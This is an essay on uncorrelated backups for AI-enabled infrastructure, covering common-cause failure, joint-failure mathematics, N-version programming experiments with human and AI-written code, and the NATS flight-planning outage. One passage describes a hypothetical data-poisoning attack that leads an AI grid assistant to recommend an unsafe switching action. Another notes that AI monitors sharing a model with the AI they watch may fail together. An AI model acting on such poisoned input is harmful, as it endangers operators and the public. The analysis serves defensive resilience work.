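# Uncorrelated backups for AI-enabled infrastructure as a national security requirement

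## Why independent backups became a national security argument

An uncorrelated backup is a second way of doing an essential job, one that does not become more likely to fail when the first way fails. Real systems meet this ideal only to varying degrees. In *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, the American security analyst Dan Geer argued that preserving such backups is a national security obligation. The same question now arises for AI-enabled infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power, water, payments or air traffic in which AI advises operators, controls equipment, or writes and maintains the software. Some of these uses rest on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that others build applications on. If the primary (the mechanism that normally performs a function) and its backup rely on the same model, one fault can disable both.

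The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 is an early and well-documented case of a backup that shared the primary's flaw. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran beside it as a "hot" standby that the on-board computer would switch to if the active unit failed. About 37 seconds after the flight sequence started, both failed for the same reason. The standby failed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) before the active unit, so the computer could not switch to it.

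The units failed because software in each one tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal velocity early in its flight. The calculation served only to align the unit before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. On Ariane 5 the value was too large, the conversion failed, and the processor shut down, as the specification required after any error of this type. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The engine nozzles swung to their extreme position, and the rocket veered, broke up and exploded.

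The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a unit is sensible when a part has broken, because its twin is almost certainly healthy. But the error was in the design that both units shared, so the rule shut down two units that had nothing physically wrong with them. Trust in the backup therefore contributed to the rocket's destruction, since the designers would probably not have specified a shutdown without a second unit to fall back on.

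In reliability engineering, redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, and diversity means doing that job by different mechanisms, so that one cause is less likely to defeat all of them. Ariane 5 had redundancy but not diversity. Its two units suffered a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. This led to a cascade failure, which spreads because one system depends on another: the units stopped, the computer received meaningless data, the nozzles swung over, and the boosters tore away. The power grid is the classic example in infrastructure. In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, the engineer Ian Dobson describes how the loss of a few grid components can weaken the rest until there is a widespread blackout, which can then bring down transport, communications and water supply.

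A single accident can involve both a cascade and a shared fault, but they need different fixes. Disconnecting two systems stops a failure in one from spreading to the other, but identical units can still fail from the same bug. Building the second unit differently addresses the shared bug, but a failure can still spread to that unit if it gets its power or data from the first.

### Geer's argument, premise by premise

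Geer, for many years the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence community, argues that people are at risk only from things they depend on. Dependence is transitive, so risk is too. If a clinic depends on a pharmacy and the pharmacy depends on a payment network, the clinic is at risk from the network even if nobody there has heard of it. Geer calls the reach of these chains "interdependence" and equates it with correlated risk. When nobody has noticed the links, very large losses are more likely than the record of ordinary losses would suggest, which he calls "heavy tails".

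The opening step of Geer's argument is close to a definition. Dependence is transitive as a matter of logic when every link is strict, but many links are looser. A hospital with three days of generator fuel depends on the grid only in outages longer than three days. This does not weaken the argument much, since Geer's remedy is to loosen links, but it does mean that counting connections is not enough to measure total risk. Geer also claims that aggregate risk rises with aggregate dependence. This appears to be an empirical claim, but it is unclear how anyone could test it, since he says later in the same essay that society's dependence on digital systems "is not estimable".

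Geer next argues that "precisely and only two" classes of cyber risk rise to the level of national security. The first is services whose purpose makes them a single point of failure. His example is the root of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns internet names into addresses. He sees defence in depth, or many layers of protection, as the only answer for these services, and as a test of the state's willingness to spend money. The second class is cascade failure. Geer does not argue that the list is complete, and it omits risks such as the theft of military secrets, so it is best read as his own definition of which losses count as national security matters.

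Geer's argument depends mainly on the distinction between random failure and deliberate attack. A second copy protects against mechanical failure because machines wear out largely independently. But an intelligent opponent who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in every copy. In Geer's words, redundancy "replicates vulnerability to sentient action but not to random events". He concludes that against such an opponent redundancy "adds to risk rather than subtracting from it", and that the defender needs diverse mechanisms.

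Identical copies give little protection against a flaw they share. The claim that they make things worse needs a further condition, for instance that an attacker gains something by breaking any one copy and need not break them all. Whether that condition holds is a question for the mathematics of joint failure. Ariane 5 also suggests that whether a failure is an accident or an attack matters less than whether one cause can disable both mechanisms, since both copies failed at Kourou without an opponent. A hostile state would look for such a cause deliberately.

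Geer conflates cascade and common-cause failure here. He presents diversity as the way to stop a cascade, and he treats mechanisms without common modes of failure as the same thing as mechanisms "that do not interdepend". But mechanisms can be independent and still share a fatal flaw, as the two Ariane units did. A few lines later he writes that redundancy stops cascades that begin with random faults and worsens those that an opponent begins, which again applies a point about shared flaws to a process of spreading. A charitable reader could note that a computer worm involves both, since it travels along connections and succeeds at each machine because they all have the same hole. Still, a law based on the essay would have to choose between a duty to disconnect, which his image of a forest firebreak supports, and a duty to diversify, which his argument about copies supports. An operator could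 satisfy either one while ignoring the other.

Geer's step from diversity to manual operation rests on the empirical premise that older manual mechanisms almost never have common failure paths between them, while software mechanisms almost always do. As indirect support for the software half, he cites research by Sandy Clark and colleagues, which found that familiarity with a body of code helps predict how quickly people discover its vulnerabilities, so reusing well-known code can do more harm than good, while commercial competition makes reuse nearly unavoidable. He offers no data for the manual half. It is plausible that a hand valve in one town and a paper ledger in another will not fail for the same reason, but manual mechanisms depend on people, and an epidemic, a strike or blocked roads could disable many of them at once. They do largely escape the threat Geer has in mind, a distant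 opponent with one piece of attack code. Analog mechanisms also tend to degrade slowly and visibly before they fail, according to SBA Research's *Analog Fallbacks* (2022), whereas Ariane's standby gave 72 milliseconds of notice.

Geer labels other premises as assumptions. He calls it "conservative to assume" that software hides dependencies in ways that manual systems could not. He also assumes that attackers have a permanent structural advantage over defenders, and that complexity increases it. His conclusion depends heavily on this advantage. If defenders could find and repair flaws faster than they introduced new ones, hardening the one digital system would be a serious alternative to keeping a second, older one.

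Geer's claim about cost is also empirical, though he gives no figures. He argues that the surviving non-digital mechanisms are "fully amortized", meaning that society paid for them long ago, and that rebuilding them after they had decayed would cost more than any state could raise. Countries that built a complete analog infrastructure therefore have an advantage over those that went straight to digital systems, but only while they maintain it. The original purchase may well be a sunk cost, but upkeep is an ongoing expense, and Geer's own conclusion adds to it.

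His central thesis is that an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option" is essential both to national security and to an inclusive society. He takes the requirement for continuous exercise from aviation, where pilots who leave the flying to automation lose their manual skill, and cites a 2013 proposal in the trade magazine *Aviation Week* that crews should fly a minimum number of take-offs and landings by hand every six months. He connects security to inclusion because some citizens prefer to live without digital services. If the law protects their choice, the older mechanisms stay in use and the state has a backup. His only worked example is cash, though he also endorses a Senate bill on running the most critical infrastructure by analog, disconnected means. He writes of security and inclusion that "you get both or you get neither", which seems too strong, because a government could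 keep hand controls in every power station without giving anyone the right to pay in cash.

### Danzig's narrower version

Four years earlier, Richard Danzig's *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) had made a similar but more limited proposal. Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its executive summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, recommends that the United States deliberately give up some benefits of digital technology to make its key systems safer. It proposes stripping systems down so that they do less and have fewer vulnerabilities, bringing in humans and other "out-of-band (i.e., non-cyber) factors", adding "diverse and redundant" digital alternatives, and investing in systems that degrade gracefully.

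Danzig's threshold differs from Geer's. Danzig asks whether weakness in digital systems would leave the United States unwilling to make a decision fundamental to its security, or unable to act on it. Some private systems meet that test, and for those he would use persuasion, procurement, subsidy and regulation, with rules that specify the required result but not how to achieve it. He would leave non-critical systems unregulated, and his proposal does not depend on how ordinary citizens pay for groceries. The remedies he accepts include people, analog parts and a second digital system with a different design.

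Danzig's slides, *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That* (2015), list "Previously Independent Processes Now Have a Common Failure Point" among the effects of digital technology, and say that this subverts standard reliability analysis. In an interview with David Walsh (2015), published as *Danzig*, he gave a more specific engineering reason for analog parts. He said that an attacker who wants to damage a power grid or a steel mill will try to corrupt both the equipment and the operators' picture of it. An analog instrument, even if it only reports what is happening, keeps the attacker from corrupting that picture. He said that grid operators were abandoning such equipment as they modernized, and that regulators should let them digitize operations while keeping some of the safety system analog.

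He also told Walsh that analog parts will not keep intruders out, and that he would not generally prescribe them for protecting intellectual property or confidential messages. A committed attacker with large resources can get around all of these measures, but they make an attack harder and perhaps easier for the defender to see.

### Geer after the outage of July 2024

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Geer (2024) responded within about a week in *It Is Time to Act*, complaining that there was nothing new to say. He had been lead author on a 2003 paper about the security risks of Microsoft's dominance, and he saw the outage as the event that such warnings had described.

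The restatement shifts the argument in places. Geer repeats that redundant components make random faults less likely to become global and intentional faults more likely to, but he adds that "a jillion devices all alike offers no protection at all". Because the outage was an accident, this brings him closer to the view that the shared cause matters more than the intent. He also turns from analog mechanisms to suppliers. He asserts that markets shrink to about three general suppliers for any widespread need, and that specialist firms serving all three create correlated risks which the three cannot see. He therefore considers security policy and competition policy "henceforth conjoined", and argues that no technology should become universal in its sphere and that society should require "pre-built, testable mitigations" for failures that operators can detect. Concentration, the dependence of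 many users on few suppliers, does make common-cause failure more likely, but three suppliers who all license the same component would still fail together, even though they would satisfy a competition authority.

A few months later, between the US election of November 2024 and the new year, Geer returned to the phrase "uncorrelated operational mechanisms" in an interview, The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*. He defined it more loosely than in the essay: either the failure of one thing does not mean the failure of another, or the thing that depended on it can drop to "a mode of diminished operation". Such a fallback keeps the essential part of a service running and requires much less from an operator than a full second system. He suggested stress tests, like those for banks after 2008, to check whether a firm could still operate if a third of network bandwidth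 disappeared and staff had to reinstall half of all desktop computers by hand. He also wanted automatic rollback wherever there is automatic updating.

In the interview, Geer still believed that attackers have the advantage, but he treated it as unresolved whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Finding and fixing them is worth the money if they are sparse and developers do not add new ones faster, but it is wasted effort if they are dense. Since nobody knows which is true, he would aim for near-instant recovery. In 2018 he had doubted this approach, arguing that instant recovery needs automation with no people in the loop, and he had compared the result to runaway trains. He did not reconcile the two positions in the interview.

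Geer also remarked that generative AI does not give the same output for the same input, as conventional software is supposed to, which makes it harder to test and debug. He wondered whether one AI would have to watch another, and how much electricity that would take. He did not ask whether the watching AI would be independent of the one it watched. If both run on the same model, the same fault could disable both, as happened with Ariane.

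### Where AI now sits in infrastructure operations

How much of this applies today depends on what operators have handed over to AI. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national research agency CSIRO, that frontier AI is "increasingly deployed in operational environments" that support energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance. By frontier AI they mean large general-purpose systems, including language models and agents that use tools, not narrow machine-learning programs.

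They describe the use of AI for advice most fully. In their hypothetical example, an electricity transmission operator buys an assistant from a vendor to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operational decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, tickets and notes on the layout of the grid. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired control room operator under time pressure accepts it. The example shows that a human in the control room is a poor backup if everything they know about the situation comes through the assistant, which is why Danzig wanted an analog gauge.

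Using AI for control goes further, because the AI then calls tools or automates decisions faster than people can follow. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for AI in infrastructure, meaning narrow permissions, isolation, a way to roll back, and human approval at set points. AI's role in software maintenance is less visible. The same models generate code, and they include code generation and troubleshooting among the possible uses of "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval or documentation. A backup may contain no AI, but if one model wrote the latest patch for both the backup and the primary, the two may share a mistake. According to the review, a compromise anywhere in the AI supply chain, from training data to update channels, can also create common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations.

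This evidence does not measure how widely AI has been adopted. Thapa and colleagues synthesized existing literature and did not survey operators, and their phrase "increasingly deployed" does not separate systems in production from pilots. A count would be difficult in any case, because operators' own records would miss some shadow AI use. The review therefore does not establish whether AI already runs power grids or waterworks.

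A pilot often runs beside the mechanism it may replace, which staff still know how to use. After the move to production, the older mechanism's crew and spare parts are an obvious place to save money. Geer's 2018 rule applies to the same transition. He wrote that people should never trust a machine learning algorithm unless they can usefully examine, on demand, why it decided as it did. They have to secure that ability "pre-dependence", he wrote, because going back afterwards will be costly "if even possible".

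## Calculating how often a primary and its backup fail together

Suppose a control system fails one time in a hundred when the service needs it, and its backup is equally reliable. If the two fail independently, both fail one time in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). This calculation is the simplest argument for buying a second system, but it overstates the protection, often by a large factor, when the failures tend to coincide.

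### Joint failure of two components

Let A equal 1 if the primary fails on a given demand and 0 if it works, and let B do the same for the backup. Their probabilities of failure are pA and pB. The product A·B equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of joint failure, P(both). The covariance of A and B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or P(both) − pA·pB. It is zero when the failures are independent.

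Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of A and B gives the correlation coefficient ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Substituting and rearranging gives:

P(both) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

With both probabilities at 0.01, the first term is 0.0001 and the square root is 0.0099. A correlation of only 0.1 adds 0.00099, for a total of 0.00109, about eleven times the figure for independent failures. Once the primary has failed, the backup fails with a probability of 0.109 instead of 0.01.

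Assuming independence produces a larger relative error when the components are more reliable. If engineers cut each failure probability to 0.001 and the correlation stays at 0.1, the probability of joint failure falls to about 0.0001. That is about a hundred times the one in a million calculated by assuming independence.

The formula also shows when a less reliable backup gives better protection than a more reliable one. If a backup fails on one demand in ten, independently of the primary, the joint probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A backup ten times as reliable, but with a correlation of 0.1, gives a slightly higher probability of 0.00109. Geer's case for slow manual mechanisms depends on comparisons of this kind. A manual mechanism that failed independently on one demand in five would be worse than the correlated backup, with a joint probability of 0.002.

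Negative correlation, where the backup is especially likely to work when the primary fails, can reduce the probability of joint failure by at most 0.0001, to zero. Positive correlation can raise that probability to 0.01, at which point the backup is useless because it fails whenever the primary does.

### The beta-factor model

A correlation coefficient describes a pattern of failures without saying anything about causes. Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model instead. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from shared causes that strike both channels at once, such as a flood or a design error, and that the rest arise separately. For two channels that each fail with probability p:

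P(both) ≈ β·p + ((1−β)·p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 and separate failures contribute 0.009² = 0.000081. The probability that both channels fail is therefore about 0.00108, almost the same as before, because β and ρ are nearly equal when failures are rare. This model makes it easier to see the effect of adding a third identical channel. Shared causes would still disable all three with probability 0.001, so the probability of total failure would fall by only about 7%, compared with 99% if failures were independent.

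In its simplest form, the model treats the channels as alike and assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. It also cannot represent channels that fail together less often than chance would predict. Finding β is the harder problem in practice. Engineers can estimate it from records of similar equipment or judge it from how well the design separates the channels, but new software has no such records.

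Testing the primary and backup together avoids assuming that they fail independently, but it takes a great many tests. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, an assessor needs about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, and about 46,000 for once in ten thousand. An assessor who establishes one in a thousand for each system and multiplies the two to claim one in a million avoids millions of tests, but only by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

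### Why separately written programs fail together

An obvious way to make software failures independent is to have separate teams write the programs without contact. In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee showed why this is not enough. Imagine every program that competent teams might write from one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which measures how hard the input is. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], where E means "the average of". The variance of θ, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so:

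P(both) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both systems would fail if their failures were independent. Because variance is never negative, pairs from this pool fail together at least that often on average, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

With an average failure rate of 0.01, two programs fail together with probability 0.0001 if each input causes 1% of the possible programs to fail. If instead a tenth of the inputs each cause a tenth of the programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures, the average is still 0.01 but the probability of joint failure rises to 0.001. In the extreme case, every program anyone would write fails on the same one input in a hundred, and a second program is worthless. These examples assume that no team copies another. Keeping the teams apart stops them from sharing mistakes directly, but they still find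 the same inputs hard.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, for instance different algorithms or programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and joint failure becomes:

P(both) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

This covariance can be zero or negative. If programs from one method fail only on one tenth of the inputs, and programs from the other fail only on a separate tenth, the two never fail together. But the methods must differ in which inputs cause failures, and methods that look different may not. Two difficulty functions can differ and still be positively correlated, so *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) overstates the result when it summarizes the model as showing that methods with different difficulty functions will have negatively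 correlated failures.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same equation to an AI that writes code and a checker that looks for its flaws. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of observed joint failures to the number expected if failures were independent. This ratio would be about 11 in the worked example above. It is specific to a given pair and its conditions of use. For example, a human checker who would otherwise be independent of the machine loses that independence by reading its verdict before forming a view.

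### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They studied N-version programming, in which several such programs run side by side and a voter takes the majority answer. Students in graduate and final-year classes wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

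The program had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that justified launching an interceptor missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The students worked in Pascal and could consult any reference books, but they could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each one because a common set might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared.

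They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the output with that of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and a discrepancy in any one of them counted as a failure. Individually, the programs were very good. Twenty-three were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times.

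Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. To test whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that no program fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would happen on 127 of a million inputs if failures were independent. The observed number was about ten times higher than predicted. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

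The faults help explain the number. The specification called for comparing angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and doubt that the specification was to blame. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities.

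Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a founder of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the result for years. They argued that the programs were casual classroom work, written without the development discipline that the method requires, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They pointed to UCLA's own experiment with six programs in six languages, where the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Joseph also objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They had counted any failure by a majority of the programs, but he argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if the majority make similar errors at the same time.

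In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, well below every rate the UCLA group had published. They say the acceptance test was only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own work. They also argue that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. In their view, the UCLA designs were practically identical because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail. They reply to Joseph that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed.

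The reply is persuasive on independence. The UCLA group had not tested statistically whether its programs failed independently. A team led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included Kelly, ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence. The reply cannot settle whether large industrial programs behave the same way, because both sides had studied small programs written by students. Knight and Leveson never claimed that large programs did, and limited their conclusion to the one application they had studied.

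When three of the programs voted, a majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs, or forty per million, which was about one-seventeenth the failure rate of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, a typical trio would have had only about one majority failure per million inputs. That estimate comes from spreading the 127 coincidences expected under independence over the 351 possible pairs of programs.

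### Repeating the test on programs written by AI

AI has made it easier to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original interceptor specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs largely on their own. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. If these programs had failed independently, about 115 coincident failures would have been expected on a million inputs, but 429 occurred. Many of the programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

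Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard the results as strong support for using several versions, because majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. There is some reason for more caution, because one very bad program accounted for over half of the individual failures, and voting is good at suppressing a single outlier. Voting removed the isolated faults but left a block of shared ones almost unchanged, so 5,452 of the 17,296 possible trios still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each and never on more than 419.

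*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the Littlewood–Miller model. It compared programs written by 14 language models with solutions that people had submitted to a programming site years earlier, for three short problems. Pairs of AI-written programs failed together more often than independence predicts, and so did pairs of human-written programs. Pairing one human-written program with one AI-written program usually worked better than either kind of same-source pair. For a problem about divisibility, with programs that failed once in 100,000 tests on average, the mixed pair was 407 times as reliable as a single program, compared with 212 times for two human-written programs and 119 times for two AI-written ones.

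This supports the idea that different inputs are hard for people and for models. The improvement is still far below the 100,000 that independence would have given. On another problem, some mixed pairs did beat independence, so negative covariance can occur in practice. The largest improvement, over 2.9 million, came from pairing human programs with weaker open models, but Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive because the human program supplied almost all of the reliability.

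### When an opponent chooses the input

All of these experiments draw inputs at random. For deliberate attacks, security researchers use a rougher measure. They search public vulnerability databases and count the flaws that affect more than one operating system. These counts tend to be low for systems with separate code and higher for closely related systems. A low count is some evidence of diversity, but it cannot replace ρ in the formula, because a database lists only reported flaws and does not give the probability that an attacker has a working exploit for both systems in the same week. The count can also miss flaws in a shared component if the database lists that component under another name.

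The calculation changes when an opponent chooses the inputs. If FA is the set of inputs that defeat the primary and FB is the set that defeat the backup, then P(both) for random inputs is the chance that an input falls in both sets, so a small overlap means a small risk. An opponent will search for the overlap and needs only one input in it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the block of shared failures covers about 0.04% of random inputs. An engineer might accept that rate, but someone who knew about the mistake with the circle could construct such an input on the first attempt.

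If the primary and its backup share no exploitable flaws, the opponent needs two attacks and must deliver the second before the operator recovers from the first. Diversity then makes the attack slower and harder, but not impossible. This benefit shrinks as the designs share more flaws. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment with ten implementations of each program, in which an attacker needed fewer exploits to compromise all the vulnerable software as the correlation between vulnerabilities rose.

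Two identical units in the same state fail on exactly the same inputs. The formula's ρ may be near 0 for failures caused by worn-out parts but near 1 for failures caused by an attack that can reach both units.

### Does a second copy add to the risk?

Geer claims that redundancy adds to risk when the opponent is intelligent, but whether it does depends on what the opponent has to accomplish. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year an opponent has a 0.1 chance of finding a design flaw that defeats every copy of that design, and a separate 0.05 chance of getting into each installed unit by a local route, such as a stolen password. A single unit then fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The table shows the effect of adding a second unit, assuming that different designs have independent flaws.

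| System | Opponent must defeat every unit | Opponent needs to defeat only one |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Two identical units | 0.102 | 0.188 |
| Two units of different design | 0.021 | 0.269 |

The first column fits a service that keeps running as long as one unit works, such as a pair of pump controllers. Geer's claim is false here. A second copy lowers the risk somewhat, because a stolen password opens only one unit. But every copy has the same design flaw, so the risk never drops below 0.1 however many copies the operator installs. If attackers could get in only through design flaws, a second copy would not lower the risk at all. A backup with a different design greatly lowers the risk, as Geer argues.

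In the second column, the opponent wins by breaking any one unit. This fits a system that holds secrets, or one in which each unit can issue a dangerous command alone. Geer's claim is true here, since every further copy is another way in. But his remedy of using different designs raises the risk to 0.269, because two designs give the opponent two sets of flaws to search. Geer's claim and his remedy are therefore right in different situations, and a rule requiring diversity everywhere would raise the risk for such systems. A backup that stays disconnected until needed largely avoids the problem, because it offers no extra way in during normal operation.

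Adding copies can also create new ways for a system to fail. If three programs vote and two are copies of the same flawed program, they will outvote the correct one. Each added component or switch can also break, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can therefore lower a system's overall reliability even without an attacker. Designers may relax other safeguards because they trust the second unit, as happened with the shutdown rule on Ariane 5. If the copies are connected, an attacker who compromises one may be able to use it to reach the next.

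Identical software does not always fail identically. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many bugs appeared only in a particular internal state and the two machines were rarely in the same state. This protects well against accidents but should be weaker against an opponent, who can repeat the attack until the second machine reaches the vulnerable state, or may be able to force it into that state.

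## How shared software disables a system and its backup

The probability of joint failure measures a risk, but an engineer needs to know what the primary and the backup have in common to reduce it. Investigators and operators have published detailed accounts of several large failures since 2022, in which apparently separate systems shared one of five things. Removing one of these can leave the others in place. For example, a backup with separately written software can still fail if it copies corrupted data from the primary.

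| What the systems shared | Incident | A change that breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| Code and input | UK flight planning, August 2023 | Keep an input that has stopped the primary away from the backup, or run different software on the backup |
| Data | US aviation notices, January 2023 | Delay the copying of data to the backup |
| Update channel | CrowdStrike, July 2024; Cloudflare, November 2025 | Update the backup later than the primary |
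| Network for service and repair | Rogers, July 2022 | Give repair staff a separate network |
| Settings in separately owned equipment | Virginia data centres, July 2024 | Require equipment to tolerate brief disturbances |

### The same code and the same input

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, lost the automatic system that processes flight plans. The system had a primary and a secondary channel. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), each channel had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but both ran identical software on identical hardware. A single flight plan stopped both channels within about 20 seconds.

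The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had converted it to a European format and added waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. The UK software then looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. After finding the entry point, it searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that were not in that plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France (code DVL). The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, thousands of miles before the UK. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. The primary system raised a critical error, disconnected itself to keep bad data away from controllers, and went into maintenance mode.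 The secondary system took over, received the same plan and did the same.

As on Ariane 5, shutting down one channel made sense only if the other was healthy. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review panel that the secondary channel was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and broken connections. Tandem's paired computers survived most of their software failures because the two machines were rarely in the same internal state. The flight-plan fault depended on the plan rather than the machine's internal state, so the secondary channel did not have this protection.

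The software had processed over 15 million flight plans without meeting this case. That is an excellent record for one channel, but it doesn't show how likely the backup is to work once the primary has failed. The review found that the plan complied fully with international rules, although Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* describes it as incorrectly formatted. Checking airlines' submissions against those rules would therefore not have stopped it. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation, so duplicate codes are a familiar problem. NATS had asked for software that could handle them, but Frequentis Comsoft missed that logic when it wrote the code, and neither company caught the omission in testing.

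With both channels down, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. NATS had seven terminals for this at its Swanwick centre, normally used to correct the few plans that the system rejected. Capacity fell from about 800 plans an hour to about 60. Controllers still had information at first, because another system stored flight data for the next four hours. But that data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route, so staff concentrated on updating data for flights already in the air. NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The disruption affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

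Repair took hours because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the queue resent the plan and the system shut down again. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the system's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The company then worked out within about 30 minutes, by its own estimate, that the plan had to be moved to a different queue.

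NATS has since installed filters that catch this combination of waypoints before it reaches the processing system. They prevent a repeat of the same failure, but the two channels still share every other flaw. A more general fix would stop the secondary from receiving a plan that has just disabled the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with hindsight that the design should have done this. Such a fix would need care, because later messages overwrite earlier ones, and losing one may corrupt the updates that follow.

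The other option is to run different software on the secondary. NATS already does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that the cost of development, integration and safety assurance was a major constraint. Neither company knew of an air traffic provider that used different backup software for flight plans. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy on software diversity and explain, with evidence, which systems have it. It did not tell NATS to buy a second program, which the Knight–Leveson result suggests might have failed on some of the same difficult inputs.

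The panel also asked about enlarging the manual fallback. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. It also said that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. Even if those staff prevented the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if a similar failure happened every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that a full manual substitute was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

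### The same data

The US Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM) system gives pilots safety notices they need before a flight. Its failure in January 2023 led to the first nationwide grounding of departing flights since the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lincoln Daily News reported. Reuters counted more than 11,000 disrupted flights (cited in National Archives, 2023).

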